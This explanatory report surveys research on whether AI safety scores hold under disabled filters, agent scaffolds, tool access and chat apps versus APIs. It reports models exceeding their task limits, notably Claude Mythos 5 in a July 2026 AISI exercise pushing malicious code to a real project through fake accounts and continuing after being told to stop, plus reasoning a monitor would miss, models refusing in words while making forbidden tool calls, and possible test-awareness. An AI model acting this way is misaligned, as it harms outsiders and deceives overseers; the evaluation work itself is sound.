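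The difference follows largely from the refusal rates. The original gpt-oss refused nearly all the open-ended biology questions but none of the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could raise only the biology score. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and neither helped much with hacking. A test with safeguards on would have badly understated the model's ability in biology but been nearly right about cybersecurity. Evaluators can't tell which case applies without measuring how often the model refuses.

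OpenAI concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability, the company's internal threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparisons behind that decision mixed altered models, unaltered models and a commercial product. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with unaltered open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). For OpenAI's o3, they used a helpful-only version in biology but the ordinary version in cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. To estimate what web browsing would add to DeepSeek's R1, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently runs on it. Of the open models, only gpt-oss received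 extra training, which makes it look more dangerous relative to the others than it is. This bias strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk. But as Wallace and colleagues warn, the total risk can still grow if each new open model adds a little to the last.

Their worst case is still only a lower bound, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and another team might find a better method. If someone does, a developer can add a filter to a hosted service but not to copies people have already downloaded. They also worked from a near-final checkpoint instead of the released one, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

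### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, and developers allow it to switch off some of their filters. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an AI agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. AISI gave the models access to the open internet and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the most the models could do.

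In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

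AISI had chosen these settings to learn what the models could do, and a filter that hides a capability makes that kind of test less accurate. But AISI also found that a model had made an attack without being asked, and the missing filters matter more in interpreting that result. Anyone estimating the danger to the public has to take the filters into account, because they might have blocked the attack. AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic also points out that AISI had disabled the safeguards that come with general-release models such as Fable 5.

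Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure comes from one exercise under unusual conditions, in which some of the instructions wrongly ruled out the only intended route to the solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had also not told the agents to avoid the open internet or to refrain from deceiving people. Some agents still behaved this way with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

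The lack of classifiers can't explain the difference between the models either, because AISI had turned them off for all seven. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in only one of its 35 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, testing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, again with the classifiers off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and examined the reasons it gave when it held back.

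| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
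| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

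Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the moment just before the real attack. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. Questioning the models alone would have made them look safer than they were, even with the same filters switched off.

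The classifiers were off throughout, so these rates don't show how many of the attacks they would have stopped. They might not have stopped them all. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified its actions with false claims. That system reviews activity afterwards, so a classifier that blocks actions as they happen might do better. To find out, testers would have to run the same scenarios with the classifiers on and off, and report both how often the model attempts an attack and how often an attempt succeeds. They would need to run each scenario to the end, because an agent that is blocked may try another route.

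By autumn 2026, cybersecurity testers normally turned filters off, which Anthropic calls standard practice in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The July incident showed that such a test can put outsiders at risk. AISI responded by adding live monitoring and requiring a specific justification for internet access. When it tested GPT-6 Astra before public release, it again turned off the classifiers, to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it. This time, language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real target, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains. The simulation protected outsiders but made the results harder to interpret. In the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed, Astra stated 89% of the time that its tool results were fabricated, so it may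 have behaved differently than it would have on the real internet.

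## Do safety scores hold when the model runs inside an agent?

GPT-6 Astra could attempt attacks in AISI's simulation only because a scaffold gave it tools and called it again after each step. Most published safety scores come from a simpler set-up, in which the model receives one question and returns one answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models, both with a single call and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards.

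### Three scaffolds, step by step

A question in the style of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, might read, "Maria, who is 24, and Ruth, who is 71, both phoned the help desk. Who couldn't work the printer?" The options are (A) Maria, (B) Ruth and (C) not enough information. The right answer is C, and B follows a stereotype about age. In a direct test, the model receives the full question with all three options and picks a letter.

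ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a loop in which the model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text as an observation, and the model continues from there. Gringras allowed up to five rounds and three tools: a calculator, a notepad and a text search that covered only the question. Here the model might search for "printer", find nothing about who had trouble with it, and answer C.

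The multi-agent scaffold calls the same model in two roles. In the first role, the model answers the question. In the second, it has a different system prompt and checks that answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model can then revise its answer once in the first role.

Map-reduce splits the task across several model calls. The first call breaks the question into sub-questions, such as "What do we know about the two callers?" and "Who had trouble with the printer?" Each sub-question goes to a separate call, called a worker, which receives only that sub-question and answers it. A final call, the reducer, receives the workers' answers with the original question and its options, and picks a letter.

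### What happened to the scores

The four benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), the sycophancy questions from Perez and colleagues, and a mix of refusal questions from XSTest and the similar OR-Bench. Across all four, 75.9% of answers were safe with a single call, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

The first two scaffolds each lowered the score by about 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically no difference. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

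The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had the data. In the rest, it answered in a single model call with somewhat different instructions. An agent that searches the web and reads what it finds could behave quite differently.

The small average for the multi-agent scaffold also combines larger changes in opposite directions. The scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. To find out why reviewing an answer might do this, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of calls. A minimal review changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias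 lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models increasingly replied that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%, and on BBQ, where it caused one extra failure for every 12 questions. On the refusal questions, the score rose by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37% of harmless requests, down from 57%. But Llama 4 Maverick refused 83% of the dangerous requests, down from 94%.

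### How splitting a task changes the question

In the printer example, the worker that receives "Who had trouble with the printer?" doesn't get the option "not enough information" and may guess Ruth. The reducer still has the full list of options, but if the worker guessed, it also has an answer that names Ruth.

Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers.

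To test whether this explained the loss, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, and measured how much of the loss disappeared:

recovery = (score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score)

Opus 4.6 answered 189 of the 200 questions safely in a single call, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore reversed 29 points of the 32-point drop, or 91%. Recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, while Llama 4 showed no recovery. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss in four models, though the restored version also told workers to take the options into account, which could have helped in other ways.

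Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. When every worker received the whole question, multiple-choice scores were identical to those from a single call (772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100). In the other test, DeepSeek answered 50 BBQ questions through a map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Its score fell by 4 points when the workers saw the original question, compared with 28 points for Gringras's own map-reduce on the same questions.

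How to interpret the 7.3 points depends on whether "the model" means the weights or the deployed system. On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek picked the stereotyped answer 2.7% of the time with a single call and 28.9% with map-reduce. A company that runs this pipeline gets those biased answers, whatever the cause. But the figures don't show that DeepSeek's weights became ten times more biased, because most of the map-reduce calls dealt with a different question. Real users rarely supply lettered options, so losing them may be rare outside benchmarks. A scaffold could lose a warning or a condition in the user's request in the same way.

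### The effect of question format

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters without any splitting. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once by choosing from options and once in their own words.

| Questions | Safe or correct with options | Safe or correct in own words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
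| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, removing the options raised the score by about 5 to 20 points. On MMLU it lowered the score, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling one. A few MMLU questions also referred to the removed options.

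The format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often when given answer options (57%, against 42% for Opus 4.6), while Opus 4.6 did so most often when answering in its own words (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). One possible but untested reason is that a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, which it would otherwise have to come up with itself.

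These gaps combine a change in answer format with a change in grading. Software read the letter answers, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the written ones. A lenient judge could account for part of the gain. The nearly equal scores on facts about AI are mildly reassuring, since the same judge marked those written answers, but they come from only ten questions.

### When averages hide opposite effects

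On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. The individual models moved much more.

| Share of answers that resist sycophancy | Single call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
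| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

From a single call to map-reduce, Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. These changes average +1.0, which is far from either model's change. Opus led Llama 4 by 38 points with a single call but was barely ahead inside map-reduce. Gemini 3 Pro is missing from the table because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the sycophancy questions in its place.

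Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. Each original question described a user and the user's opinions, and some models copied these details into the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 did so in a quarter. When a set included such a detail, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results.

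A similar problem affects another summary of the data. Gringras calculated how much of the variation in all the results each factor explains. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%, which could suggest that scaffolds hardly matter. But each result is a single pass or fail, and most of the variation in such data comes from differences between individual answers. If p is the overall pass rate, the total variance is p × (1 − p). Leaving the other factors aside:

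scaffold's share ≈ variance of the four pass rates / (p × (1 − p))

The pass rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% imply that the scaffold accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in results, close to the published figure. Even if one scaffold passed 46% of questions and the other three set-ups passed 76%, the scaffold's share would be only about 8%. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some tests are harder than others. With a single call, models passed 91% of the BBQ questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions.

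The scaffold's 0.5% share also omits effects that cancel out between models or benchmarks. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score rose by 9.7 points with the multi-agent scaffold and fell by 37.8 with map-reduce. Someone who plans to deploy DeepSeek needs both figures and can't get them from the scaffold's share.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank these models if the study had used other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or very good, so the score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

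Gringras, the study's only author, built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Small choices about prompts or how to read answers could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. However, Opus lost more than any other model under map-reduce, 15.5 points on average, which is evidence against simple favouritism. Without Opus, the overall map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. Part of Opus's loss depends on Gringras's decision to count unreadable answers as unsafe, which affected 5.7% of its multiple-choice answers under map-reduce. Leaving those answers out reduces its loss on multiple-choice questions from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

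All four benchmarks are also proxies. They cover bias, flattery, misconceptions and needless refusals, and Gringras didn't test deception, weapons knowledge or hacking.

### When the model can act

A model with a calculator and a notepad can give a bad answer but can't do much harm. Other researchers have compared what models say in chat with what they do when they can transfer money or open patient records, and found much larger changes.

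*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests in several settings. In one, the model had no tools and answered in prose. In another, it could see the tools it would need but was told to reply in prose. In the last, it was told to carry out the request with the tools.

| Harmful requests refused | No tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
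|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points in every model tested when it moved from chat to using tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B look equally safe in chat, but with tools one refuses 10% of harmful requests and the other 78%.

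Telling the model it was an agent, without showing it any tools, had little consistent effect. Showing it the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even though the model still had to answer in prose. A chat test that shows the model no tools may therefore overstate how often a product refuses, even in conversations where the product never uses its tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. It still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were present, so the models probably still detected the harm. But they were less likely to refuse at the same level of apparent harm. The experiment can't show which stage of training caused this. Some of the gap may also come from the different scoring the two settings needed, since a language model judged the prose and a program looked for harmful tool calls.

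*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports an even sharper drop, with the refusal rate falling from 58% to 3% when the input also contained an agent role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools. The model and the requests stayed the same.

A drop in the average doesn't show whether the same requests are involved. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, therefore followed matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and counted only those that a model had refused in chat:

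transfer failure = requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Across five open models, this was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R looked safest mostly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A scaffold that made it use tools more often could remove that protection. The requests in the agent setting also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the tools.

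When a safety reminder replaced a neutral system prompt, the failure rate fell from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The chat result therefore predicts the agent's behaviour better under some instructions than others.

These were all open models, many of them small. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported the clinical data. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 219 runs out of several thousand. A tester who read only the final message would have counted these runs as refusals. However, the experiment had no chat condition, so it doesn't show how often these models would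 have refused without tools.

Requiring a model to act through a tool call can make harmful choices more common, though more realistic agent settings don't always produce more harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses 94 conflicts in which a model can protect its goal by doing something harmful. When the model described its next step in a sentence, it made a clear choice in 92% of its responses, and 52% of those choices were harmful. When it had to make a tool call, it made a clear choice in 87% of its responses, and 85% of those were harmful. The overall rate of harmful choices rose from about 48% (0.92 × 0.52) to 74% (0.87 × 0.85).

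The experiment then placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox. The model made harmful choices less often as it had to find and piece together more of the facts itself. A test that lays out the whole dilemma in the prompt may therefore overstate how often an agent would make harmful choices in ordinary work.

All of these experiments assess the tool calls that a model writes. Unlike in the UK exercise of July 2026, no real outsider was at risk, and a real bank or hospital might have blocked many of the calls. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that a refusal rate from chat shouldn't be used in place of one from an agent. Gringras's results are compatible with this, because a scaffold that passes on the whole question and asks only for an answer may barely change an average score, while access to harmful tools can change what the model does with the same request.

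### What developers publish about their agents

Tests of the agent itself would show whether safety scores hold for a particular product, but few developers publish them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They include chat products with tools, browser agents, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Nearly all run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

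Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system and its tests) for the agent as well as its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They found published scores on tests of ability for nine. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), reports safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

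These numbers reflect what companies have published, and a company may test its agent thoroughly but keep the results private. When Staufer and colleagues asked companies for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The survey is also almost a year old, and some companies may have published more since.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works through tasks with little chance for the user to step in. In 2025, security researchers found that attackers could take control of it through text on a malicious web page. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. A system card for the underlying model wouldn't cover this risk, because the attack depends on the browser feeding web pages to the model.

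Responsibility for testing is less clear on business platforms. HubSpot supplies templates and the connection to OpenAI's models, while its customers choose the instructions and decide which actions need a person's approval. Neither side fully sees what the other contributes. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but has published neither the method nor the results.

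## Do results from the API describe the chat product?

Most safety researchers use language models through an API, while most of the public uses a chat app or website, where the provider adds its own instructions and filters and may switch between models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which used models mainly through APIs.

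Researchers have a practical reason to test models through the API. A script can send it thousands of requests, while chat sites limit or block automated use. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate a browser, but their queries didn't get through, so they entered every prompt by hand.

Several teams have sent the same prompts to both the API and the chat app. The results differ often enough, especially on sycophancy, that an API score is a poor substitute for testing the app. The app does worse in most comparisons but better in some, and nobody outside the companies has established why.

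### The election tests of 2024

In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested how AI models answered voters' questions. Their software sent each question to several models' APIs at once, according to Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*. When a reporter later used the same software to ask about common climate myths, Claude refused to answer one question.

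API tests like these may not show what voters read, because a voter would ask the chat app, and the provider may have configured the app to send election questions to an official website. In that case, a wrong answer from the API shows only what developers can get from the model. Likewise, a good answer in the app is no evidence about a voter-information tool that someone else has built on the API. In 2024, there was little data on how much these differences mattered.

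### Seven chat systems and their APIs

The broadest comparison so far comes from Stanford University. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini between March and May 2026. They matched each one to the closest model name in its provider's API.

They used nine benchmarks. Six measure general ability, such as school mathematics and common sense, and from these they selected 858 especially informative questions. The other three supplied 200 questions from the bias benchmark BBQ, 200 difficult factual questions, and 100 pairs of personal conflicts that test for sycophancy. They asked each system every question five times by each route.

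The researchers put much of their work into ruling out uninteresting explanations for a gap between the app and the API. Their software opened a new chat for each question, waited until both the app and the API were ready, and submitted the prompt to both within seconds, so an update between the two submissions was unlikely. They turned off memory, other personalisation, and tools such as web search. They couldn't turn off tools in Gemini, so they asked it not to search in both the app and the API. They stripped the formatting from the app's answers and scored both sets of answers with the same program.

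Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The sycophancy test had by far the largest gap, at 11.9 points. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points.

The API scored lower than the app in only seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Two of those seven differences were statistically significant, both for GPT-5.3 Instant, on BBQ and on a test of sentence completion.

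The apps were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly with probability p, the expected agreement is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A question with p = 0.95 therefore gives agreement of about 91%. Average agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps, a difference of 2.1 points.

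The least consistent result came from GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. Its accuracy fell from 94% through the API to 75% in the app, and its agreement fell from 96% to 78%. The accuracy gap also varied a lot between the five runs. This variation is consistent with ChatGPT handling some runs differently, but it doesn't show what changed.

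Wang and colleagues conclude that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a model version. They compare the gap between the API and the app for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5.0 points on average, with the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Those two models, both tested through the API without step-by-step reasoning, differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the 4.5 points ignore the direction of each difference. GPT-5.4 scored 1.3 points lower than GPT-5.3 on average, so going back a version would have raised the average score.

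### Sycophancy in the app

The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair contains a post whose writer the forum judged not to be at fault and a version rewritten from the other party's point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent asks about the same evening in the rewritten version. A model that tells both of them they were not in the wrong is siding with whoever is asking.

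| Pairs in which the model sided with both parties | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% |

Haiku's gap of 28.4 points is the largest in the study. It contradicted itself in about a quarter of these conflicts through the API, but in more than half in the app.

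Klem and Peters used the same collection of posts in a larger study of 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They measured how often the models sided with both parties, along with three subtler behaviours in answers to people whom the forum had judged to be at fault: validating the person, softening criticism, and accepting the person's framing of events. Averaged over all four measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 82% of cases in the app and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini.

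DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with a lower rate in the app (61%) than through the API (68%). The whole difference came from siding with both parties, which it did in 82% of pairs through the API and 43% in the app. It softened its criticism slightly more often in the app, as the other three did. So a product can be more sycophantic than the API in one behaviour and less so in another.

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to the apps three times, and 15 of their 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion whichever repetition they used. Setting the API's temperature to zero, which three of the models allowed, didn't change any conclusion. However, GPT-4o scored the subtler behaviours, and some of what it counted as sycophancy may be ordinary tact.

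The study suggests that DeepSeek's result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent judgments could support. But the same Chinese company provides both the app and the API, so culture could explain the gap between them only if it had shaped the app more than the API, and the study has no evidence of that.

The two studies also disagree about ChatGPT. Both tested whether version 5.3 sided with both parties. Klem and Peters found a rate 24 points higher in the app than through the API, while Wang and colleagues found one 3 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smaller study had only 100 pairs, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point disagreement. It also used enterprise accounts, and the dates and exact instructions may have differed. Whatever the reason, the gap found in one study can't be used as a standard correction for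 converting API scores to app scores, even for the same version of the same product.

### When the ranking changes

A buyer or regulator may care less about the exact scores than about which system is safest. To see whether API rankings hold in the apps, Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by each route and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With n systems, no ties, and d the difference between a system's two ranks, it is:

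ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the sycophancy table above, GPT-5.3 Instant ranks last through the API and third in the app, so its d is 4. Gemini 3 Flash Fast drops from second to fifth, for a d of 3. Three other systems move by one place and two stay where they were. The squared differences add up to 16 + 9 + 3 = 28, so ρ = 1 − 168 / 336 = 0.5.

The correlations averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.07 for school mathematics to 0.96 for the factual questions and TruthfulQA. The lowest came from tests that nearly every system passes. On MMLU, for example, all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, so a change of one or two questions can reorder the list. Two rounds of API testing would probably also rank the systems somewhat differently. On the factual questions, scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and the order barely changed. Large differences between systems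 in the API results therefore usually appeared in the app too, but small ones often didn't.

The reversal on BBQ involves small differences. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A company that wanted the ChatGPT version with fewer stereotyped answers would choose differently depending on which scores it used. But with 200 questions, the API lead amounts to fewer than three questions, which is little reason to prefer either version. The app lead is about six questions, and in a separate check GPT-5.3 Instant's app score varied by about as much across three accounts, from 90.7% to 93.9%.

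### Long conversations about delusions

These comparisons all use single questions, while some of the most serious reports of harm involve people who talked to a chatbot for hours. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton University tested longer conversations in autumn 2025 for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route (ChatGPT or the API). Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, felt the beginnings of mania or wanted to explore odd ideas. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

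Two assistants graded every reply. They marked each instance of four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. Adding up the strengths and averaging over turns and conversations gives an intensity per reply:

| Average intensity per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
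|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it suggested outside help about 40 times as often, though these suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then became rarer. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Testing through the API would therefore have overstated the danger of ChatGPT with GPT-4o and slightly understated it with GPT-5. It would also have overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API and by 69% in the app.

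With 14 conversations per combination, only the larger differences are convincing. GPT-4o's gap in harmful behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, while GPT-5's is less than half its standard error. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 over all eight behaviours. They agreed most on suggestions of outside help (0.68), where the difference was also most striking, and much less on sycophancy (0.21). The main results stayed the same when GPT-5 did the grading.

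The project also had results from API tests of the same 14 opening prompts in August, when GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, the same endpoint showed the reverse, by a similarly large factor. An unannounced update is a likely reason. A team that tested the API in August and the app in October would have found a large gap between them, even if the two matched on any given day. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by sending requests to both within seconds of each other.

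### Pseudo-science, sensitive topics and personality tests

In Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, the models rated the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnic groups and migration, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both routes gave sensible ratings to two control statements, one of them established science and the other long refuted. On the argument itself, the gaps ran in both directions:

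| Average credibility rating | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1, November 2025 | 35 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2026 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15 | 36 |

Some of this may come from the sampling rule. Scarso and colleagues set the API's temperature to zero, which nearly always produces the most likely answer, but they couldn't control the settings on the websites. Suppose a model gives a rating of 15 with probability 0.5, and ratings of 50 and 60 with probability 0.25 each. At temperature zero it answers 15 every time, but answers sampled with those probabilities average 35. Gemini's results were similar, with API ratings that were always 15 and web ratings that ranged from 15 to 60.

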